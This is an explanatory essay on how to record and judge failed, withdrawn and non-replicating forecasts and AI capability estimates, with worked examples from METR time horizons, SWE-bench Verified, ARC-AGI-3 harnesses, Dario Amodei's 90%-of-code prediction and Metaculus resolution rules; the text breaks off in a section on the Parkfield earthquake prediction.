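# Retracting Forecasts and Capability Estimates: How to Record Failed, Withdrawn and Non-Replicating Predictions

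## Failed predictions and withdrawn estimates: the basic distinction

Forecasters publish probabilities for future events, and laboratories publish measurements of what AI systems can do. Some of these numbers turn out to be wrong, and their authors withdraw others. A retraction is a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published forecast or estimate, and the original stays readable. An outcome record is a dated entry containing a prediction, the rules for judging it, every later change to it, and its result.

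A record of failed and withdrawn predictions has to prevent two errors. The first is losing track of a failure because nobody wrote the prediction down precisely, or because someone quietly changed it, so that nobody can later show it failed. The second is counting a failure as disproof when nothing properly tested the claim, either because the measuring instrument was broken or because the forecast had allowed for that outcome. Guarding against only one of these errors makes the other worse. If forecasters can cancel any failure by finding fault with the test, their forecasts will never count as failed, but treating every bad outcome as a refutation means rejecting sound forecasts along with foolish ones.

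Failed predictions can disappear without any dishonesty. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, describe how people give a known outcome a higher probability than they would have given it beforehand. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants stated their expectations before an outcome and afterwards remembered them as closer to what happened than they had been. The same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, so hindsight does not affect every judgement in the same way. A dated entry removes the need to rely on memory for what was predicted.

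Vague wording, like a bad memory, makes it hard to tell that a forecast failed. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people in which most interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. It also repeats a joke by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and he won't be wrong if they don't.

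### Predictions, measurements and intervals

A prospective prediction is a claim about an outcome, recorded with a date before anyone can observe that outcome. The date helps readers tell prediction from postdiction, a distinction that Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) draw in *The preregistration revolution*. Researchers postdict when they generate a hypothesis from observations they already have, and predict when they test a hypothesis on new ones. A finding loses credibility when they present postdiction as prediction.

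The claim also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for which outcomes make it right, wrong or void. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, asks that readers of a question be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies its terms. "When will the United States collapse?" is too vague to meet this standard, but a question about the country's score in a named report for a named year would meet it.

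Most forecasters on such platforms give a probability forecast, a number for how likely the event is, instead of a flat yes or no.

A measurement is a claim about the present. In AI the commonest kind is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. The 50% time horizon is more elaborate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it against the clock. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

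p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from one half. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

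Any such number comes with uncertainty, which researchers often express as a confidence interval. On its earlier set of tasks, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the time-horizon work's main authors said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, not the particular interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed very many of these intervals and every assumption behind them held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Falling outside one interval does not refute a value, because a false assumption may have put the interval in the wrong place.

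### One forecast: the model falls short on a sound test

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster publishes on 1 March an 80% probability that some AI model will score at least 70% on a named coding test of 500 problems by 31 December. The entry gives the test, the threshold and the date, but not the settings under which the model has to take the test.

Suppose first that the best score by the deadline is 55% and that the test is sound. If the 500 problems are a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% interval around that score runs from about 51% to 59%, so an unlucky draw does not explain a gap of 15 points. This is a miss, because the test was sound and the result meets the criteria for the prediction being wrong.

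A single miss cannot show that the forecaster was wrong to give 80%, because an 80% forecast leaves a 20% chance of the other outcome. Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, makes this point in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* about the 2016 US election. In the last days of the campaign, most analysts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 95% chance of winning. Gardner calls it the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" to say those analysts were wrong simply because the less likely candidate won. He also reports that Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, almost had to pound the table to make policymakers see that an 80% chance of something leaves a 20% chance of its not happening.

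The result is still a poor one, and arithmetic gives a sense of how poor. The Brier score, a common measure, takes the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. The failed 80% forecast scores 0.64. It would have scored 0.04 had the event occurred, and a forecaster who shrugged and said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. Compared with a rival who had said 20%, the failure favours the rival by four to one, since the rival gave it a probability of 0.8 and our forecaster gave it 0.2. That is real evidence, though a reader with good reason to trust the first forecaster could reasonably hold on to that trust. (The score also ignores the margin. A best result of 69% would have cost the forecaster exactly as much as 55%.)

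A single event can contradict a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Showing that a forecaster's other probabilities are wrong takes a series of outcomes. If the forecasts are independent, someone whose 80% forecasts are well calibrated should expect about two in ten to fail, and has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The chance of at least four out of five failing is under 1%. Forecasts about AI often aren't independent, because several can rest on the same expected trend. Five such predictions can all fail in one slow year, and should then be counted as closer to one failure than to five.

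The forecaster's expectation of fast progress depended on other assumptions as well as the theory, so the miss alone does not show that the theory is wrong.

### The test turns out to reject correct answers

Now suppose the score is again 55%, but in February engineers find that some of the test's grading code rejects correct solutions. The nearest real case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems drawn from real bug reports and widely used by AI developers to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in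 the problem description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

Applying OpenAI's percentage to the invented test gives 82 faulty problems out of 500. A score of 55% means the model passed 275. If it failed all 82 faulty problems, it may have truly solved any number of them, from none to all, so its proper score lies between 55% and 71.4%. The 70% threshold falls inside that range. Dropping the 82 problems gives 275 out of 418, or 66%, which again looks like a miss, but the forecast was not about this shorter test.

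So the discovery means that the prediction no longer counts as a miss, but it doesn't count as a success either. Once the laboratory that produced the 55% figure disavows it, the figure is a withdrawn measurement. Unless someone can regrade the answers in a way the criteria allow, the prediction's outcome is void, because it reached its date without a valid test. Anyone who still cites the 55% as disproof makes the second of the two errors, and a forecaster who claims vindication is no better justified.

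Whether a fault raises or lowers scores also matters. If the engineers had found that the test accepted wrong answers, the true score could only have been lower than 55%, and the forecast would still have failed. A real test can have both kinds of fault. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions from its training data, which tends to push scores up. A forecast that had succeeded on this test would therefore deserve the same scrutiny as one that failed. A replacement test is not automatically safer. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken.

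### The forecaster withdraws before the date

Suppose instead that on 1 September the forecaster withdraws the 80% estimate without offering a new number. Readers learn that the forecaster no longer endorses the claim, but they learn nothing directly about the claim itself. Some model may still reach 70% by December, and readers can't tell from the withdrawal alone whether the forecaster saw discouraging evidence, lost interest or feared embarrassment.

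A forecaster who withdraws a prediction on Metaculus stops receiving scores from that moment but keeps the scores for the time the forecast stood. The platform's aggregate forecast for those earlier days also stays the same. In Metaculus's own example, a participant forecasts 60% for three days of a five-day question and then withdraws. The event occurs, and the participant receives credit for the three days and nothing for the last two.

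It seems right for any outcome record to keep a withdrawn forecast without counting the withdrawal as a miss. The forecaster gave the public a probability of 80% from March to the end of August, and people may have acted on it. If withdrawal erased the entry, a forecaster could make twenty bold claims, withdraw those that looked likely to fail in the final weeks, and show an excellent record. Counting the withdrawal as a miss would be unfair to the forecaster, who may have been right to have doubts, and the deadline had not arrived.

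### A second laboratory gets a different score

In the last version, the first laboratory reports 55%, and a second laboratory runs the same model on the same test and reports 72%. This is a non-replication, meaning a repeat study that does not find the earlier result, whether or not it shows that result to be false.

Some disagreement between estimates is normal. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two independent, unbiased studies measure the same quantity with equal precision, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time, because both estimates contain error. But a 17-point gap on 500 problems is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the laboratories more likely ran the model differently.

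Such differences can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize organisation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that presents the games to the model and passes back its moves. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

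OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, and its post recommends its own programming interface to readers. But ARC Prize itself later found a large gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With both at maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness measures how models compare under one minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it, so neither score is a correction of the other.

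Readers quickly lose track of which harness produced a score. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness.

Whether the invented forecast came true depends on which run counts, and the forecaster did not specify that on 1 March. A clause naming the official settings would have settled the question. Without one, each side can choose the laboratory whose result it prefers. The second score does not show that the first was faulty or that the model improved.

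### Wrong about the present

In all these versions someone had made a forecast, but an estimate can be wrong without one. If a laboratory says that a model's 50% time horizon *is* ten hours, it is describing a model that already exists, and the claim can be false on the day it is published.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a case of this in METR's own work. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure for fitting the success curve included a term that penalised steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too high. Removing the term cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' figures less, although the models themselves had not changed and no forecast had come due.

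The confidence interval did not reveal the mistake either. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, far more than the size of this mistake, but METR computes them by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, and every refit used the same faulty procedure. These intervals account for sampling variation but not for errors in the analysis, so an old value can be wrong even when the corrected value falls well inside its interval.

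Errors in estimates of current capabilities also affect forecasts, because forecasters resolve their predictions against published measurements. For example, a forecaster might predict that some model will pass a horizon of nine hours, and a model might then be published with a horizon of ten. If a correction months later lowers that figure by 20%, to eight hours, and no other model has passed nine, a prediction that had been counted as a success becomes a miss, even though the forecaster did nothing to change it.

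## Defining a miss before the outcome is known

The invented forecaster got into difficulty by omitting one detail, the test settings, but real forecasts usually omit more. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Critics have since called the prediction false, and Amodei has called it "absolutely true". They could disagree because he had not specified whose code he meant or what counts as writing it.

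In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei answered a question about jobs by saying that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

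### The fields of a record

A record should start with the exact claim, copied from the original, because a paraphrase can change its meaning. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) changed the "may" in the twelve-month sentence to "will", so its readers would blame Amodei for a prediction he didn't make. Fortune (2026) gave the deadline for the 90% claim as six to nine months, which would allow him three extra months. The twelve-month sentence isn't worth recording without a probability, because a claim that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong, as with Tetlock's forecast about aliens.

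Amodei gave no probability for the 90% claim either, beyond "I think". In the same talk he put 70 or 80 percent on a much larger prediction, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. Anyone scoring the coding forecast has to guess the probability he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance by the six-month mark. At 65%, the failure is mildly embarrassing, but a listener who thought he was nearly certain would judge it much more harshly.

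The record also needs the date of the claim and the date it falls due. Fortune's report of 13 March 2025 places the talk in that week, so the six months ended in the second week of September. Commentators and Amodei himself have got this wrong. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* said that more than six months had passed, but it appeared about a week before the deadline, in the week of the 2 September court ruling on Google's search business. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Amodei said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it was more than ten months old. His error was in his own favour, because it would have moved the deadline to about the end of 2025.

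The population is whatever the claim covers, in this case a body of code. All code seems the more natural reading, because Amodei spoke of a "world" and named no company. When he later defended the prediction, he also cited Anthropic and some of its customers as places where it had come true, which would be an odd defence of a claim about Anthropic alone. However, he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could mean that he was describing Anthropic's own engineers. Redwood Research judged the prediction on this narrower reading, and called doing so charitable.

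"Written" needs a unit that someone can count. Figures from early 2026, well after the deadline, show how much depends on the unit. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents, programs that write and edit code by themselves, in 22% to 29% of a large set of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history, and attributed 6.7% of them to AI in the projects it followed in March. In April Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, according to a news report cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Part of the gap arises because Google's engineers are a different population from GitHub's users, but all three figures could be correct because they count different things. The criteria also have to cover code that AI drafts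 and a person rewrites. One start-up founder told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote "or initially drafted in some way" 90% of the code for the parts of websites that users see, though he thought the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

A record should name the data source and its version. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US contributors to Python projects put on GitHub in late 2024. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a figure of about 29% from *Science*, evidently from the published version of the same work, and said that AI "now" wrote this share of functions. The 2025 preprint's data stop in December 2024. A forecaster who mistook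 the publication date for the measurement date would be judging what happened after Amodei spoke by a figure from before he spoke.

The threshold here is 90%, and a tolerance clause specifies whether 89.6% meets it. The clause should also cover results whose error range spans several points and includes 90%. Without a rule set in advance, the forecaster can round 89.6% up to 90% while a critic calls it a miss.

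Someone has to apply these rules. Amodei judged his own forecast, and The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which gave the prediction an F. Neither is a satisfactory judge. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and the platform appoints a Resolution Council for the questions it considers most important. The council is a person or group named in advance in the question's criteria.

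The last field is the theory the claim tests. For AI to write 90% of the code, the models have to be good enough and programmers have to use them. If the forecaster has not said which of these the prediction tests, they can always blame a miss on whichever one they care about less.

### One class for every outcome

Every possible outcome must count as exactly one of hit, miss or void. To test a draft, its writer can list the possible results, including no result at all, and check how each would be classified. Suppose a draft counts the forecast as a hit if Anthropic reports at least 90%, and as a miss if an independent study finds less than 90%. The forecast would be both a hit and a miss if both happened, and unclassified if neither did.

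Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and concedes that even well-made questions rarely anticipate every outcome. Adding "anything else is void" to a draft covers the remaining outcomes, but it can also allow misses to be recorded as void, so the record should list the specific causes that make an outcome void.

A question can pass this test and still be very unlikely to resolve "No" in practice. Suppose the forecast is a hit if Anthropic reports at least 90%, a miss if it reports less, and void if it reports nothing. A company at 95% would probably publish the number, and a company at 50% would probably keep quiet. The forecaster can then expect only hits and voids, however wrong the forecast is. Metaculus warns that questions like this bias forecasts and create bad incentives. An outside judge could estimate the share if the company reports nothing. Alternatively,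 the forecast could be "Anthropic will publish a figure of at least 90% by September", which would count silence as a miss but is a different prediction.

Sources can also disappear or change their methods. Metaculus replaces a defunct or inadequate source with a functional equivalent unless the question's author has written otherwise. A record can be more specific by naming a fallback source and requiring the old method for as long as anyone can still apply it. This matters for AI forecasts because a change of method can move published values, as METR's correction did. The outcome is void only if both the old method and the fallback fail.

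### Amodei's defence and the replies

According to Redwood Research, Amodei said in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He added that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". In the interview with Patel, he said that it had happened "at least at some places".

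Redwood Research disagreed, estimating that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% for all code that was of any use, including single-use scripts. Some of its evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers cannot check it. Redwood objected less to the prediction than to Amodei's failure to admit that it was wrong.

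Anthropic's later figures don't settle the matter. In Nolan's January 2026 article, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, says that AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson says 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, the company's leaders reach "90% or more" by including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because it cannot trace every line that Claude writes and some of the other lines are auto-generated.

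| Whose code | What counts | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Any of the units above | September 2025 | Miss |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | Autumn 2025 | Miss, if Redwood Research is roughly right |
| Anthropic's | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Autumn 2025 | Unclear |
| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged lines | Autumn 2025 | Hit |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | May 2026 | Unclear, since "more than 80%" may or may not reach 90% |

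Amodei's misses give his critics only limited support. Anthropic says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before February 2025. If that share had reached about half by October, anyone who expected it to stay near 5% was also wrong, arguably by more than Amodei was.

### Applying a proper record

Two entries recorded in March 2025, one for Anthropic's code and one for all code, could have settled this. The Anthropic entry would have specified a count of lines merged in the 30 days to 13 September. It would also have included a request for the company to provide a figure and a written method by the end of the year, and named an outsider to make an estimate if the company did not.

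Anthropic seems to have published no such figure in 2025, so the outsider would have had to decide. Amodei's "70, 80, 90%" dates from about the right time, but he gave no definition, and his answer to Benioff suggests that the average across teams was below 90%. Redwood Research's 50% dates from about a month after the September deadline, but the share was rising over this period, so it was probably no higher than 50% in September. The most likely verdict is a miss, though it would depend on an estimate that no outsider can verify. An outsider who trusted neither source would have to call the forecast void.

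The entry for all code is easier to score, and it is a miss. The 30.1% from Daniotti and colleagues is a baseline from before the prediction and covers only open-source Python. Two other figures date from within the six months. In April, Microsoft's chief executive said that AI generated about 30% of the company's code. In early September, Claude's answer to The Information, based on various industry surveys, was 20% to 25% of the code that goes into use. These numbers are rough, and a chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but they would have to be too low by a factor of about three for the forecast to be right.

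Figures from after the deadline belong in a separate part of the record. Fortune estimated 20% to 40% for most other businesses in January 2026, and Google's 75% came in April. These figures help show how late the prediction may turn out to be, but they cannot change a miss in September 2025 into a hit.

### Logging changes to the criteria

Criteria sometimes need to change after forecasters have made their predictions, for example because someone notices an ambiguity or a data source closes. Readers can accept this if they can see what changed and when.

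Epidemic forecasters have built a public database for this purpose, described in *The Zoltar forecast archive* (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2021). It held forecasts of the US COVID-19 outbreak from over 40 research teams. A project's organiser first defines the units (such as states), the targets (such as weekly cases) and the dates for which teams can submit forecasts. Each model can have only one forecast per date. Zoltar stamps every forecast with its upload time and runs up to 47 automatic checks, which reject errors such as a decimal number where the target is a calendar date. When the organiser uploads the observed values, the software computes the scores.

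The upload timestamp makes it hard to backdate a forecast, but the organiser can still update the observed values. A revised case count changes the scores of unchanged forecasts, so a record should note which version of the data was used to calculate each score.

The best models for handling changes to the rules come from preregistration, in which researchers deposit a study plan before they see the data. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* advises researchers to report every departure from the approved plan and to ask the journal's editor before making a substantial one. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of public attitudes to AI in facial surgery, promises a table with the original decision, the change, the reason, and the result of the originally planned analysis. The last column is the most useful, because readers need to see both results if a forecast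 is a miss under the old wording and a hit under the new.

Researchers often leave such changes out. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Many of these deviations were probably harmless, and the journal had given the articles a preregistration badge without reviewing the plans. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude another 11 plans, some because they lacked basic details and some because it was unclear which document was the final plan. In two cases, the final plan could not be reconstructed from the several versions and partial updates. The log therefore has to show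 which version was in force on each day, because dated files alone may not make that clear.

### What happens when nobody checks

Medicine has the most experience with stating outcomes in advance. Many countries legally require researchers to register a clinical trial and its outcomes beforehand, and hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, a set of guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether these rules work. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the outcomes in the article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change.

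Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes, the main results a trial exists to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring the additions. Omitting planned outcomes and adding new ones can make a trial with a disappointing main result look successful. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to establish motives or harm to patients.

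The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, and the registry entries and protocols were publicly available. The study shows that registration and endorsement were not enough by themselves, but it had no comparison group of journals that did check, so it can't show how much checking would help. Checking took one to seven hours per trial, so anyone keeping a forecasting record with hundreds of entries will need to plan for that time.

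### Do tight criteria test the wrong thing?

A critic could accept all this and still object that a precise record tests something nobody cares about. People were interested in Amodei's prediction because they wanted to know how AI would affect programmers' jobs and the pace of AI research, and the share of merged lines is a poor guide to either. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that "the denominator isn't fixed". If a programmer still writes the same 100 lines a week by hand and has AI add 900 lines of tests and throwaway scripts, AI writes 90% of the code without taking over any of the programmer's old work.

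Amodei accepts much of this, and told Patel that 90% of lines is "a very weak criterion". Anthropic's data also support the critic. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the median researcher in a March poll of 130 staff estimated that AI had increased output only fourfold, and Anthropic suspects the true gain was smaller.

Loose wording lets each reader test a different claim and report the result as if everyone had meant the same one. It is better to write several narrow predictions, each closer to the real concern than the last. In the interview with Patel, Amodei lists suitable milestones: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and eventually demand for engineers falls by 90%. Each could have its own entry and date. Redwood Research suggests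 forecasting how much AI speeds up engineers.

Part of the objection still holds, because the most important milestones are the hardest to measure. Nolan reports that in January 2026 Amodei predicted that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is much closer to what people want to know, but without agreed terms it is likely to lead to the same argument in January 2027. A panel of judges can handle vaguer questions, but people then have to trust the panel. Strict records may also discourage people from making specific predictions. Redwood Research worries that its own criticism could have that effect, and promises to praise executives who make meaningful short-term forecasts.

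### A specimen record

The entry below covers the narrower reading of Amodei's claim. It is a reconstruction made with hindsight, so it illustrates the format but is not a fair test of him. The change in its log is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | AI will write at least 90% of Anthropic's code within six months. Original words: "I think we'll be there in three to six months" |
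| Probability | 65% (Redwood Research's guess; Amodei gave none) |
| Date made | Week of 13 March 2025 |
| Date due | 13 September 2025 |
| Population | Code merged into Anthropic's shared repositories, excluding training data and auto-generated files |
| Quantity | Share of lines merged in the 30 days to the due date whose final text came from an AI model. A line that a person rewrote counts as human |
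| Source and version | First figure for that period that Anthropic publishes with a written method, by 31 December 2025. Later revisions go in the log. If there is none, or it uses another definition, the judge estimates a range from evidence about the period |
| Threshold and tolerance | 90.0%, with no rounding up |
| Hit | The published figure, or the judge's whole range, is at or above 90.0% |
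| Miss | The published figure, or the judge's whole range, is below 90.0% |
| Void | There is no usable published figure, and the judge's range has 90.0% inside it |
| Who decides | A named person with no stake in Anthropic or its competitors, and a named substitute |
| Theory tested | AI models are improving fast enough to take over most routine programming at a company that adopts them eagerly |
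| Change log | 20 April 2025: added "excluding auto-generated files". Reason: neither people nor AI models write them. Result under the old wording: also a miss |
| Result | Probable miss, from the judge's estimate. Anthropic published no qualifying figure |
| Later figures, not used for the result | 70% to 90% (spokesperson, January 2026); more than 80% of merged code (May 2026) |

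## Deciding whether a forecast failed or was never tested

The judge in the specimen record had to choose between a miss and a void outcome with little evidence. A judge in that position can easily look first at whether the forecast seems right, and then find reasons to accept or reject the test. Answering five questions in a fixed order, with the verdict last, makes this harder. In the table, a "reading" is the observed value that the judge uses.

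| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the date passed? | Open, unless the event has already happened or become impossible | Go to 2 |
| 2. Is it clear what happened? | Void: facts unclear | Go to 3 |
| 3. Does the producer still endorse the reading? | Use a corrected value or the fallback source. If there is neither, void: withdrawn measurement | Go to 4 |
| 4. Do the criteria cover what happened? | Void: criteria do not fit | Go to 5 |
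| 5. Does the result fall where the criteria said the prediction would be right? | Miss | Hit |

Question 1 has an exception because a forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true before that date, though it can rarely fail before then. At question 2, the judge may have to wait, since good data often arrive after the due date. An answer of "not yet clear" is a reason to void the forecast only if waiting doesn't resolve it.

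Question 3 depends on what the forecast was about. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what an organisation does or states from questions about the truth, where the organisation's figure is only an acceptable approximation. Its example of the second kind is the number of COVID-19 deaths in the US in 2021 according to the Centers for Disease Control. If the agency retracted its count, a forecast about deaths would lose the measurement used to judge it, but a forecast about the number the agency would publish on a given day could still be judged. Metaculus acknowledges that many questions don't make clear which kind their writers meant.

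A figure can also change without the original having been wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on several benchmarks, including OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer. The OSWorld result went from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, according to an edit note that gives no reason. If the first figure was a mistake, the judge should replace it, but if the new figure comes from a better model released later, the judge has to check whether that model came out before the deadline.

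### Ambiguous and annulled questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two resolutions that close a question without scoring it. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict or nobody published the information. It resolves a question as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. Usually the wording didn't anticipate what happened, or events overturned an assumption behind the question, such as that a data source would keep its method. Better wording can prevent many annulments, but it can do little about contradictory reports.

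Metaculus can annul a forecast even when nobody has made a mistake. It takes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today and the chance if today stays dry. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the dry case because it can no longer be tested.

Judges can sometimes resolve a badly worded question by reading it sensibly. Metaculus gives the hypothetical example "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese City by 2030?", which plainly means another one after 1945. A sensible reading could not resolve a question on whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question was about the first such feature, but its writer didn't know that Facebook already had one when the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, although annulment seems to fit the platform's present definitions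 better.

Such labels are common in older data because "Ambiguous" was the only option until April 2023. Even Metaculus's examples of annulment carry the old label. The boundary between ambiguity and annulment is still unclear. Metaculus lists a data source that has disappeared as a cause of ambiguity, but it also lists "an organization will provide information" among the assumptions whose failure can lead to annulment. A judge who writes out the reason does not have to decide where the boundary lies.

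Metaculus may re-resolve a question if the original decision was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions provide for re-resolution in advance, such as an election question that resolves on the first call and re-resolves if the final count disagrees. Neither rule clearly covers a measurement that the judge reasonably relied on but its producer withdrew months later, as happened with METR's inflated time horizons. An outcome record should therefore specify how long after the due date a correction can still change the result.

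Metaculus demands a higher standard of evidence for a complaint about a question's criteria if nobody raised the problem before the question closed. This is because an early complaint usually comes before anyone knows whom it will help, whereas people who complain afterwards may just be unhappy with their scores. Metaculus still allows late complaints, and banning them would be a mistake because some are valid. OpenAI's engineers, for example, found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified long after developers had begun to report scores on it.

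### How often questions end up void

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They work at FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, and wanted to know whether AI agents could write questions as well as people do. Their agents wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 and annulled three, giving an estimated annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%).

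Bosse and colleagues present this as better than Metaculus, but the interval includes 8%. Their questions also covered events only about three months ahead, and Metaculus says questions get harder to write the further ahead the events are. All three annulments came from missing data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the figures from being collected, and in the other two, the sources allowed by the question did not publish the necessary data.

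The annulment rate also depends on who is judging. When AI agents resolved the full set, they annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions (0.3%), including just one of the three the expert had annulled. The model that did most of the resolving tended to accept search results at face value, without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A very low annulment rate can therefore be a sign of careless judging.

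### Parkfield: the earthquake that came late

Parkfield is a small community on California's San Andreas fault, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted the next one. The average gap was about 22 years, but the 1934 earthquake had come a decade too soon for a regular pattern. They proposed that stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a fixed limit, and that a smaller shock can occasionally set off the main one early, as they thought had happened in 1934. They therefore left 1934 out and fitted a line through the other dates:

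T = 21.71n + 1836.2

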